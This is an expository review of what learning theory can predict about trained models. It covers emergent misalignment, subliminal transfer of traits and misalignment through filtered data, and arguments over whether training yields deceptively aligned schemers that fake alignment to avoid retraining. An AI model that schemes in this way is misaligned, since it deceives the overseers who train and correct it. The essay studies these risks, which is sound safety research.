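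Training on the evil answers produced much more misalignment than training on the incorrect ones, which produced almost none, at least by the strict measure used. That measure required an intent to harm or the promotion of illegal or clearly unethical acts. The models trained on evil answers kept nearly the same scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while those trained on incorrect answers got worse, so misalignment is not simply a loss of ability. The experiment also shows that the manner of the answers matters when the questions are the same, which fits the control with insecure code for a security class. But openly malicious answers are not very narrow data, so it is less surprising that the malice spread.

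Li and colleagues tested the persona account more directly by comparing fine-tuned models with models that had only been told to be evil. The instruction made answers harmful, but how harmful they were had no consistent relation to their distance from the harmful dataset. In the fine-tuned models, harmfulness correlated strongly with distance. This counts against the idea that fine-tuning switches on the same evil character everywhere, but it is compatible with a tendency that is stronger on some prompts than on others.

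They also questioned an earlier result by Soligo and colleagues, that models trained on different harmful datasets have nearly the same direction of misalignment in their activations. In Olmo, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. The similarity between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction from its activations lowered its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from them raised it to 15.3%. Datasets of similar form therefore share a direction, but not all harmful datasets do. The comparison of narrow and general solutions can still hold within one dataset, but its results may not carry over from advice to code.

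The form of the fine-tuning data has a large effect, separate from that of its content. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice, keeping the content as similar as they could, the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5%.

Differences in answer length can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. When the safe answers were much longer, 40 of them seemed enough to realign the model, which then seemed to resist the risky data. With answers of similar length, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model became misaligned again. Earlier work had linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden turn in the adapter's weights, but the two did not consistently occur together in these runs. The initial misalignment did appear,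 so the paper's title is more sceptical than its results. The results do not support the claim that a little good data reliably repairs the model.

Some of these disagreements may come from differences in measurement. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that reported rates of misalignment depend on the questions, the judging model and the thresholds. They tested eight models and 13 datasets on eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. Models with almost the same overall rate could differ widely in what they did wrong. The paper describes the cause of emergent misalignment as still contested, because each explanation rests on a different mixture of models, data and training settings.

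### Subliminal learning

Training data can also change a model's behaviour in ways that have no visible connection to the data's content. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls. The teacher then continued lists of random numbers, and the researchers removed every response that contained anything except numbers in the right format. They fine-tuned a student, a copy of the model without the instruction, on these lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%.

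Misalignment spread in the same way. One teacher was a model fine-tuned on insecure code, and its student was trained only on numbers the teacher generated, excluding those with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions.

The simplest version uses a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher is trained to recognise digits, and its extra outputs change only because they share earlier layers with the other ten. The student starts from the same random parameters and is trained to copy the three extra outputs on images of pure noise. Its training includes no digit images or labels, yet it recognises more than half of the test digits.

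### The one-step argument

Cloud and colleagues proved that this must happen to some extent under certain conditions. Suppose the teacher and the student both start at θ₀, and the teacher takes one small gradient step Δ that lowers some loss, such as the error on digits. The teacher's outputs on an unrelated input then differ from the student's by approximately *J*Δ, where *J* is the table of gradients of the outputs on that input at θ₀.

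The student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference. That step is

Δ′ = η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ

To see whether it points the same way as the teacher's step, take the inner product of the two:

Δ · Δ′ = η‖*J*Δ‖²

The right-hand side is a squared length, so it can't be negative. The teacher moved in the direction that lowers its loss fastest, so a small student step with a positive inner product lowers that loss as well. The only exception is when *J*Δ is zero, meaning the teacher's step didn't change its outputs on the unrelated inputs. The argument doesn't depend on the content of those inputs.

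In the model with two weights, for example, a teacher that starts with weights (0, 0) and learns to output 5 for the input (1, 2) ends with weights (1, 2). A student that also starts at (0, 0) is trained to copy the teacher's output of 1 for the unrelated input (1, 0). The student's weights become (1, 0), and its output for (1, 2) rises from 0 to 1, closer to the teacher's 5. If the unrelated input is (2, −1) instead, the teacher's output is still 0, so the student's weights don't change. If the student starts at (3, 0), copying the teacher's output for the input (1, 0) moves its weights to (1, 0), and its output for (1, 2) falls from 3 to 1, further from the teacher's.

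The theorem covers a single small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) calls it local and notes that it does not guarantee later steps stay aligned once the teacher has moved far from the start. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes the same limitation and studies longer training in the digit experiment. The theorem also does not give the size of the effect. An inner product barely above zero would satisfy it, so the theorem could not have predicted a rise from 12% to 60%.

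### Transfer between different models

Cloud and colleagues mostly saw no transfer when the teacher and the student came from different base models, which suggested that a shared starting point might be necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using families of small models whose developers had varied the starting parameters and the order of the data separately. They counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

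| Teacher and student (Pythia models) | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer even occurred between different architectures, with a median of 2.5 points. A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, but the effect is far weaker without one. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so these results don't contradict it. So choosing a teacher from another model family lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

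Researchers also disagree about the optimiser. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in three models of about seven or eight billion parameters when training changed all the weights instead of using LoRA, or when plain gradient descent on random batches replaced Adam. Tang and colleagues got transfer with both changes at once in a model of 160 million parameters, though plain gradient descent needed a much higher learning rate. Transfer therefore requires neither LoRA nor Adam, but both may matter a great deal at ordinary settings.

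It is less clear what in the numbers carries the trait. In Hadley and Gultepe's *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), adding random noise to the weights shared by teacher and student made transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. Noise should have weakened transfer if it depended on meaningful associations, such as cats with the number nine. Tang and colleagues found that part of the signal lies in how often each number appears. When they replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, 40–92% of the transfer remained in Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that Schrodi and colleagues traced much of the effect to a few positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens.

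These positions would be good ones to filter out, but finding them requires versions of the teacher with other traits, which a developer who doesn't know which trait to look for may not have. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026), methods that estimate how much each training example contributed to a behaviour did not work consistently. A KL penalty works better but can make the model worse at the intended task. In one experiment in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), it lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 29.6% to 3.6%, but accuracy on the intended task fell by 12.3 percentage points. A penalty on movement along the direction of the unwanted trait lowered the rate to 6.5% without that loss, but using it requires knowing the direction.

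A teacher model can pass on more than simple traits such as animal preferences. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on a numerical task, had it continue lists of words, and filtered out anything related to the task. A student trained on the teacher's full next-token probabilities for this text learned to do the task better than a linear predictor could, but a student trained only on the words did not learn it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that students sometimes develop a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's.

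### Before training and after a trial run

Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that a medical school might fine-tune a model on bad medical advice so that it writes convincing wrong answers for students to correct. The same model should still be truthful when it marks the students' work.

A developer who plans to fine-tune a model on exercises containing bad medical advice can expect the model to behave badly outside the exercises too. Nothing in the data limits the bad advice to the exercises, and ordinary fine-tuning on such data tends to make the model give bad advice more generally. Stopping early is unlikely to prevent this with medical data. The developer can measure how close other prompts are to the training data in the original model's activations, and can expect questions that ask for advice to be affected more than most others. A sensible precaution would be to add a KL penalty on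 other kinds of prompt, or to add correct examples of marking to the training data. Bakman and colleagues found that examples from the affected domain largely removed the misalignment in their experiments, while thousands of general safety examples did not reliably help.

If another model writes the exercises, the developer should also check where that model came from, because a teacher that shares a base model with the student can pass on traits that no reader would find in the text. The one-step argument gives the direction of the student's first step, but it can't be used to predict which traits will be noticeable after thousands of steps.

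None of this lets anyone predict before training whether 1% or 20% of the answers outside the exercises will be harmful, which kinds of harm will appear, or how much a penalty will reduce performance. To find out, the developer has to fine-tune the model, preferably with several random seeds, and train a second copy on correct answers of the same length for comparison. The developer then needs to test both copies on the work the model will do, since a model can do well on general safety questions and still mark a dangerous answer as correct.

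## Arguments from inductive bias to what a model aims at

A model can also behave well for a reason its developers did not intend. Some AI safety researchers worry that training could produce a model with a long-term goal of its own, which meets the training objective only to further that goal, for example because developers would otherwise retrain it. They call this deceptive alignment or scheming. Such a model could get exactly the same training score as one that shares its developers' aims. Since the score wouldn't distinguish the two, the result of training would depend on the inductive bias.

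*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) illustrates the problem with an example from Ajeya Cotra. A network learns to tell blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another, and is then tested on the same shapes with the colours swapped. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape fit the training data equally well, but the network consistently sorts by colour. Hubinger asks which solution training would find if the choice were between a model that shares its developers' aims and one that only appears to.

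### Three models with the same score

Hubinger assumes that training is so varied and difficult that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. He describes three kinds of model that would meet this condition. An internally aligned model has the developers' objective as its own goal. A corrigibly aligned model aims to find out what the developers want and do it. A deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal, and meets the developers' objective because doing so serves that goal.

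He explains the difference with an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, in which God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he has the same values as God, Martin Luther because he wants to do whatever the Bible tells him, and Blaise Pascal because he is afraid of hell.

Hubinger thinks that researchers understand the inductive bias of deep learning too poorly to compare the three directly, so he considers two scenarios. If path dependence is high, similar training runs can produce very different models, depending on what each learned during training. If it is low, they all reach essentially the same simple solution. He leans slightly towards low path dependence but accepts that the truth could lie in between.

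### If path dependence is high

In this scenario, the outcome depends on how many changes a model needs to reach each end point and how much each change improves its score. Hubinger assumes that training first produces proxies, which are rough substitutes for the objective. In an experiment with the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and an agent trained to collect it learned to go right instead.

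An internally aligned model needs perfect proxies, but the closer a proxy is to the objective, the fewer training cases can correct it. *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* (Xu, 2020) gives the example of a proxy that agrees with the objective in 99% of cases, which leaves one case in a hundred to improve it. Meanwhile, training teaches the model more about the world, eventually including the training process. Hubinger thinks the proxies are very unlikely to become perfect before then.

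A corrigibly aligned model doesn't need perfect proxies. Once the model represents the objective in its knowledge of the world, training can replace the proxies with a pointer to that representation. Hubinger considers this easier than perfecting the proxies but still slow, because the pointer has to pick out exactly the right thing. For example, a duckling that follows the first thing it sees will usually follow its mother, but not if a person raised it.

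Training only has to extend an existing proxy into a long-term goal to produce a deceptively aligned model. A model that understands its training would then meet the objective as well as its knowledge allows. Which long-term goal it has would no longer affect the score, so training would stop changing the goal, except through regularisation such as weight decay. Hubinger concludes that this is the shortest path of the three.

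The argument depends on the step from a proxy to a long-term goal. Xu notes that a model that cares only about the current training episode gains nothing from deception. He expects training to favour a goal without this limit, because "care about apples" is simpler than "care about apples in this episode but not others". The English phrase is simpler, but a network that has only ever planned within one episode may have no machinery for planning beyond it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a different reason to expect long-term goals: networks tend to learn robust high-level concepts, and goals defined by such concepts may carry over to longer periods. But it rates this route to harmful long-term goals as very unlikely to plausible, depending on the inductive bias and on how people use the model.

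Proxies may also be easier to correct than the argument assumes. A comment on a later essay about scheming cites a CoinRun study by Langosco and colleagues (2023). In that study, placing the coin at random in a couple of per cent of training episodes was enough to make the agent seek it. But the agent was far too limited to scheme, so the result does not show what would happen in a model that understood its own training.

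### If path dependence is low

In this scenario only the properties of the finished model matter. Hubinger considers two: simplicity, meaning the length of the shortest code for the model's algorithm, and speed, meaning how little computation the algorithm needs each time it runs. For simplicity, he treats a model as the sum of three parts:

length = knowledge of the world + planning procedure + goal

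All three kinds of model need about the same knowledge and the same ability to plan, so only the length of the goal differs.

| Kind of model | What the goal has to specify | Extra reasoning at each run |
|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | The whole training objective | None |
| Corrigibly aligned | A reliable pointer to the objective | A little, to look up the objective |
| Deceptively aligned | The simplest long-term goal | More, to work out that meeting the objective serves the goal |

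As the objective becomes more complicated, the first two goals need longer descriptions, but the third does not. A preference for simplicity therefore favours deception once the objective is complicated enough, while a preference for speed works against deception.

Hubinger expects simplicity to matter more than speed. His main evidence is double descent. On a translation task, language models just large enough to fit the training data did worst on new data. He infers that a preference for speed generalises badly and that developers will therefore move away from it. But the experiment varied the size of the model's internal representation, which changes the number of parameters as well as the amount of computation. It also tested a hard limit on size, not a mild preference for less computation among models that are all large enough to fit the data.

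Hubinger measures the overall disadvantage of aligned models in bits. If training favours deceptive models over aligned ones by 2ᵇ to one, developers have to add *b* bits of selection towards aligned ones to even the odds. He thinks ten bits, or about a thousand to one, might be easy to overcome, but 10,000 bits could require a fundamentally different kind of training. He does not know which figure is closer to the truth.

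### Carlsmith's counting argument

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines a more direct argument that training will probably produce a schemer. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score well, but a schemer could score well with almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or staples. More of the possible high-scoring models are therefore schemers.

Carlsmith doubts the last step because it treats training as a random draw from all the high-scoring models. He compares it to guessing where Bob went for dinner. There may be ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but we learn little from that if Bob might prefer Mexican food.

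He also shows how quickly selection can overcome a large number of schemer-like goals. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent can at least halve the number of remaining possibilities. A hundred extra steps would then be enough, and a large training run may have more than a million. But this works only if the loss distinguishes schemers from other models, because if they perform identically, the gradient favors neither.

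Carlsmith therefore relies on a weaker version, which he calls the hazy counting argument. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a good account of why training would avoid them all. He calls the argument unprincipled and informal, but it is the one that influences his view.

### Bias through reward and bias as an extra criterion

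Carlsmith also distinguishes two ways simplicity could affect the outcome. A simpler goal could free parameters that the model can use to get more reward. Or simplicity could be an extra criterion, so that training favors the simpler of two models even when they get the same reward.

If simplicity matters only through its effect on reward, Carlsmith estimates that it matters very little. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. A schemer would need to represent honesty anyway, so it would save only the difference in length between pointers to two concepts that the model already has. If there are 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, 50 bits are enough to identify an average one. At one parameter per bit, the saving is at most about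 50 parameters.

Carlsmith concludes that a schemer's extra reasoning probably outweighs its saving in parameters. He imagines a network that can perform up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If a schemer needs ten of them to work out that it should meet the objective, it uses 0.1% of its available computation. Even on a generous estimate that scheming saves a million parameters, that is only 0.0001% of the network's total. He warns that the calculation is rough, particularly for models that can do this reasoning in parallel with other work or store its conclusion.

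### The comparison with overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. Their example is a network trained to add two four-digit numbers, for which there are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. After training on 992 problems, the number of functions that fit all of them is

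19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly all other problems. By a counting argument, the network should therefore fail on new problems, but in practice it generalises.

They trace the error to the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no known reason to favour any. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. "Random" has no definite meaning until one specifies how to draw the chord, and the probability is 1/3 if one picks its two end points at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a random radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random anywhere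 in the circle.

Belrose and Pope reject Carlsmith's weaker version for the same reason, since there also seem to be many ways for a network to overfit. They put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Their comparison shows that a large number of functions doesn't imply a high probability, but it gives much less support to their estimate of 0.1%. The addition network's success shows that training favours functions that work on new problems of the same kind. A deceptively aligned model would also do well on such problems, so ordinary test scores aren't evidence against deceptive alignment.

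### Counting parameter settings

In the discussion after the essay, Hubinger replied that his argument counts parameter settings rather than functions. Simple functions are usually produced by more settings, so counting settings doesn't necessarily predict overfitting.

In the addition example, suppose the network's parameters are a program of one million bits, and any bits the program doesn't use can have any value. A general rule for addition might take 1,000 bits. A table of the answers to the 992 training problems takes more than 14,000, because each answer needs about 14. The rule leaves over 13,000 more bits free, so more than 2¹³⁰⁰⁰ times as many parameter settings implement it. The count for the table already includes every program that uses the table for the training problems, however it answers the others.

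The reply repairs the argument more than it defends the original wording. In his talk, Hubinger said there was essentially only one Christ but a huge number of Pascals. That sounds like a count of goals rather than parameter settings, since many parameter settings can produce even a single function. He also conceded in the discussion that nobody understands the parameter space of real networks well enough to do the count.

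In the simplified picture of a program, however, it is easy to see what the repaired argument needs. Suppose an aligned model has to fix *p* bits to point to the developers' objective, and a schemer has to fix *m* bits for the machinery that scheming requires and an aligned model doesn't. The schemer's goal can be any of the long-term goals that the remaining bits might spell out. If everything else is equal, the odds of drawing a schemer at random from the settings that fit the training data are at most

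2^(*p* − *m*) to one

The variety of possible goals does not raise this limit. It only means that specifying the schemer's goal may take almost no information, so the counting argument and the simplicity argument are the same, as another comment on the essay points out.

If *p* is 50 bits, as Carlsmith suggests, and *m* is zero, the odds could be as high as 10¹⁵ to one in favour of scheming. If *m* is 60, they are about a thousand to one against. Fifty parameters hardly affect the reward of a model with a trillion, but they make an enormous difference when counting parameter settings. The two sides therefore need to agree on how simplicity affects training before they can agree on how much it matters.

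Hubinger takes *m* to be close to zero, because a schemer can work out what to do each time it runs and doesn't need to store the conclusion in its weights. Carlsmith thinks the extra reasoning might need parameters of its own. Nobody has measured *p* or *m*.

### Whether training favours short descriptions

The low-path-dependence argument assumes that training favours algorithms with a short description. Evidence that networks are biased towards simple functions does not establish this, because different measures of simplicity often give different results, as they do for parity. The comparison of gradient descent with random draws of weights, which Hubinger cites, does not establish it either, because counting weight settings leaves out the optimiser's part of the bias.

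Belrose and Pope appeal to other measures of simplicity, arguing that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change slowly with their inputs, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues. But a function can change dramatically on a few inputs and still count as simple by such measures. One example is the function of 20 bits that returns 1 only when every bit is 1. Flipping a single bit can change the output for only 21 of the 1,048,576 possible strings, so the function's average sensitivity is about 0.00004, compared with 20 for parity. Transformers learn this function easily. A bias towards low average sensitivity is therefore weak evidence against scheming.

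Singular learning theory compares simplicity with performance more precisely. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that training could settle on a simplistic reading of human values even when the data fully specify the correct one, because a simpler solution can outweigh a lower loss. But simplicity matters less as the data grow. A difference of 50 parameters adds at most 25 to the learning coefficient, the theory's measure of complexity, and with a trillion examples, a difference in loss of less than one billionth per example would cancel that out. Training may therefore favour an aligned model that performs even slightly better, provided that gradient descent behaves like the Bayesian learning the theory describes.

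Adding the three lengths also assumes that a model has a separate goal that training can change without altering the rest. Belrose and Pope think this is unlikely, because networks usually do better when training adapts all their parts to one task. They regard goals as descriptions of patterns in behaviour, not as components that cause it. If they are right, it makes no sense to compare the lengths of two goals while holding the rest of the model fixed. Carlsmith also doubts that goals in real networks are cleanly separate, but he does not think this rules out scheming.

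### Path dependence and pretraining

Hubinger cites mixed evidence on path dependence. When researchers fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, several times on the same data, some of the models generalised alike and others very differently. Grokking, in which networks eventually find the exact rule whatever they learned before, suggests low path dependence, but it is best documented on small arithmetic tasks. Researchers have since measured how much training runs differ in accuracy and in some kinds of behaviour, including emergent misalignment. Nobody has measured how much they differ in the long-term goals in Hubinger's scenarios, so nobody knows which scenario better describes how models acquire those goals.

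Pretraining changes both scenarios. A count over all possible programs describes only a network trained from scratch. Hubinger guessed that pretraining alone would not produce deceptive models, because predicting text is a simple objective. He was more worried about later training for something complicated, such as human approval. For that stage, *p* and *m* should count only the changes that fine-tuning has to make to the pretrained model.

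This could lower either number. Text about helpful and honest people gives a model material from which fine-tuning can build an aligned assistant. But the same text describes people who pretend to be loyal, and some of it discusses deceptive alignment directly. In 2023, GPT-4 gave Carlsmith an accurate definition of the term. The experiments on bad medical advice suggest that fine-tuning favours tendencies that already strongly influence ordinary text, but they do not show whether aligned or deceptive tendencies have more influence.

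Pretraining also makes one prediction of the pure simplicity argument look odd. If training finds the simplest long-term goal regardless of the path it takes, a model trained only to get gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, if that goal were simplest. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions and points out that most accounts of scheming involve a goal related to the training task. Such a goal would be easier to explain by the path training took.

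### What each side would have to show

Anyone arguing that training favors scheming because it is simpler would need to choose a measure of simplicity before training and show that it predicts which of two equally high-scoring solutions training will find. The study of narrow and general misalignment is a useful example, because the researchers built both solutions and linked the outcome to properties they could measure. A similar test could use harmless goals, with one model that pursues the intended goal directly and another that pursues it as a means to something else. The measure would have to predict the outcome for many such pairs, including pairs that weren't used to choose it.

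Sceptics would need to show that training favours direct pursuit of the intended goal in models that can plan over long periods. More evidence that networks do well on held-out data would not be enough. Evidence that *m* is large would help, such as a finding that models trained to pursue one goal as a means to another consistently need more parameters or reach a higher loss.

Existing demonstrations of deceptive behaviour mostly don't test whether deception would arise or grow when training never shows or rewards it. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) points out that training a model on examples of deception can't show whether it would.

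A theory of inductive bias might also not be enough to settle the dispute for either side. Carlsmith notes that differences as small as 0.1% of a model's computation or 0.0001% of its parameters might affect the outcome less than when developers happen to stop training.

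## What knowledge of the algorithm leaves undetermined

The same algorithm and data can produce different models, because some choices in training are random. Training programs usually take a random seed, a number that determines choices such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the examples. Engineers rarely have a reason to pick one seed over another. If a behaviour depends on the seed, they can't tell from the algorithm whether their model has it.

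In an early demonstration, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting values of a small output layer. On held-back sentence pairs of the same kind, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

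The researchers then tested the copies on sentence pairs that would mislead a model that relies on shared words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. Accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would score 50%. Other results hardly varied. When the first sentence was passive ("The student was stopped by the doctor") and the second reversed the roles ("The student stopped the doctor"), no copy scored above 4%. One could therefore say that this procedure produces models that rely on word overlap, but not how heavily a given copy would rely on it.

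McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that attract training equally, so small chance differences determine which one it reaches. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later found that the copies that used syntax and those that relied on word overlap lie in separate basins of the loss landscape.

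### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) named this general problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-back data from the same source. Separate runs go wrong in different ways because the data don't determine which cue to use. The paper contrasts this with failures like the pneumonia model's, in which using the wrong cue improves performance on the training data, so every run goes wrong in the same way.

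"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" tested for underspecification by changing something that did not affect the ordinary test score, such as the seed, and comparing the resulting models on inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour. It found evidence of the problem in every application it studied, including medical imaging and predictions from health records.

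Underspecification can occur even when the theory of the algorithm is complete. It occurs in the earlier linear model *f* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, whose single training example has input (1, 2) and output 5, if both weights start at random values with mean 0 and variance 1. Gradient descent ends at the exact solution closest to the start, so every run predicts 5 for (1, 2). But training moves the weights only along (1, 2), which leaves the prediction for the perpendicular input (2, −1) at its starting value. Over many seeds, that prediction averages 0 with a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2. The theorem about the closest solution holds exactly in every run and gives the correct average, but each model's prediction for (2, −1) depends on the seed. All the models would get a perfect score on a test set of multiples of (1, 2), such as (2, 4) and (3, 6).

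Starting both weights at zero would remove the variation here. But a network with hidden layers needs random starting values, because units that start out identical receive identical gradients and stay identical.

### Seeds in larger models

Changing the seed has little effect on how well a model does on the training objective itself. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the loss of a language model with 300 million parameters varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.008, equivalent to a change of less than 1% in the typical probability of the correct token. Varying only the starting values or only the order of the data produced nearly as much variation as varying both. These estimates come from five runs each, but they suggest that any small disturbance is enough to produce most of this variation.

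Scores on particular tasks are less stable. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using eight random seeds. Benchmark accuracy varied greatly between seeds, even when the data order was fixed. Perplexity, which is calculated from the loss, stayed relatively stable.

In some cases the average over seeds describes almost none of the individual models. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, randomised its last attention layer and its output layer in 80 ways, and trained each version further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When the questions made up 5% of the data, most of the 80 models scored close to zero because they hadn't learned the answer format. When the questions made up 10%, the models split into two groups,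 one scoring near zero and the other scoring 25% (the score for guessing) or above. When the questions made up more than 20%, all the models performed at roughly the level of guessing or better. For a model three times as large, 10% was enough for this.

Zhao and colleagues also trained hundreds of small transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. One-layer models never succeeded on the longer numbers. Once the models had three layers, some runs did very well while others with the same settings failed, and the share of successful runs rose gradually with size. Knowing what an architecture can represent may explain why the one-layer models failed, but it isn't enough to predict which random seeds will succeed in the deeper models.

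Larger models may learn a given ability more reliably. *PolyPythias* (2025) extended the Pythia models to ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested these runs on continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned to do it. All the models with 160 million or 410 million parameters did, though at different points in training.

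But larger models can still have this problem. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recogniser built on a two-billion-parameter language model six times, starting from identical weights. The runs' word error rates differed by 0.04 percentage points on recordings like those in the training set, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a more varied collection. The run that did best on the familiar recordings did worst on Common Voice. With an eight-billion-parameter version and three seeds, the differences were 0.06 and 2.66 points.

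The seed also affected how evenly the smaller system served different groups of speakers. It accounted for 85% of the variation in one measure of the gap between ethnic groups, while the degree of audio compression accounted for 8%. For gaps by age and gender, compression mattered more than the seed. Training on about twice as much speech, with more variety, reduced the seed's influence but did not eliminate it. This fits the linear example, where a second training input in a new direction would have determined the remaining prediction.

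Part of the variation in scores between seeds is measurement noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. The smaller model's error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated standard deviation with unlimited test data was only 0.21. Most of the apparent difference between seeds therefore came from the choice of test examples. For the larger model the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the difference between its seeds was real.

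Comparisons between training methods can give consistent results even when individual models vary. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested an extra stage of training on artificial data in models with three billion parameters. The benefit was similar across three seeds, although one secondary measure improved in only two of them. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that a language model's scores for human-like cognitive biases could change substantially with the fine-tuning seed, but averages over seeds showed stable trends.

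Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in safety training. Their paper, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, examined 150 models with a billion parameters each. How often the models' refusals failed depended strongly on the data, but which prompts they failed on depended mainly on the individual pretraining run. None of these studies repeated the pretraining of a leading commercial model, which would be extremely expensive.

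### Scaling laws

The quantity that varies least between seeds is also the one that researchers can predict best. Within a family of architectures, the loss on new data falls as a power of the amount of data, the number of parameters or the amount of computation, provided that the other two don't hold the model back. In its simplest form, such a neural scaling law reads

*L* = (*c*/*X*)^α

where *X* is one of the three quantities and *c* and α are constants. (Many versions add another constant for the part of the loss that no model can remove.) If α is 0.1, ten times as much data multiplies the loss by 0.79, and halving the loss takes 1,024 times as much. On a graph with logarithmic axes the law is a straight line. Engineers can therefore measure the loss of several small models and extend the line to a much larger one.

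The exponent α has to come from those measurements. Simon and colleagues write that no framework can reliably derive it in advance across realistic settings. One family of explanations traces the law to the data. Suppose text contains a long list of patterns, a model learns them in order of importance, and failing to learn pattern *i* adds *i*^−(1 + α) to the loss. A model that has learned the first *n* patterns is then left with a loss of about

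*n*^−α / α

which is a power law. But to predict α this way, someone would have to measure how quickly the importance of patterns falls off in real text, and what counts as one pattern may depend on the model. Simon and colleagues note that the exponent may also depend on the architecture and the optimiser.

Forecasting a model's loss is not enough to predict what the model can do. In the experiments on addition, the typical result jumped at a certain model size, while the chance of a successful run rose smoothly. An engineer who trained only one model at each size could easily have misjudged how performance changes with size.

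### Learning rates that carry over

We can also work out from theory how some training settings should change with the size of a network. Suppose a unit multiplies *n* inputs, each 1 or −1, by weights and adds the results. If the weights are random with a typical size of 1/√*n*, the terms partly cancel, and the sum has a typical size of 1 whatever *n* is. The changes made by a training step don't cancel. Adam moves each weight by about η, the learning rate, in the direction that lowers the loss, so for the example it is learning from, the sum can change by about *n*η. With *n* = 1,000 and η = 0.001, that is a change of 1. With *n* = 10,000, the same learning rate produces a change of 10, which is ten times the sum's typical size. Dividing the learning rate by ten brings the change back to 1.

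The general rule is

η = η₀ × widthᶜ

and in this case *c* is −1. The maximal update parameterisation, or µP, supplies such exponents for the learning rates and starting weights throughout the network. Simon and colleagues explain that as width grows, every choice of exponents that neither blows up nor leaves the network idle leads to either lazy or rich training, and µP is the choice that makes it rich. An engineer can therefore tune the learning rate on a narrow, cheap network and use it for a wide one. In experiments with transformers of different widths, the best learning rate fell as width grew under the usual settings but stayed nearly constant under µP.

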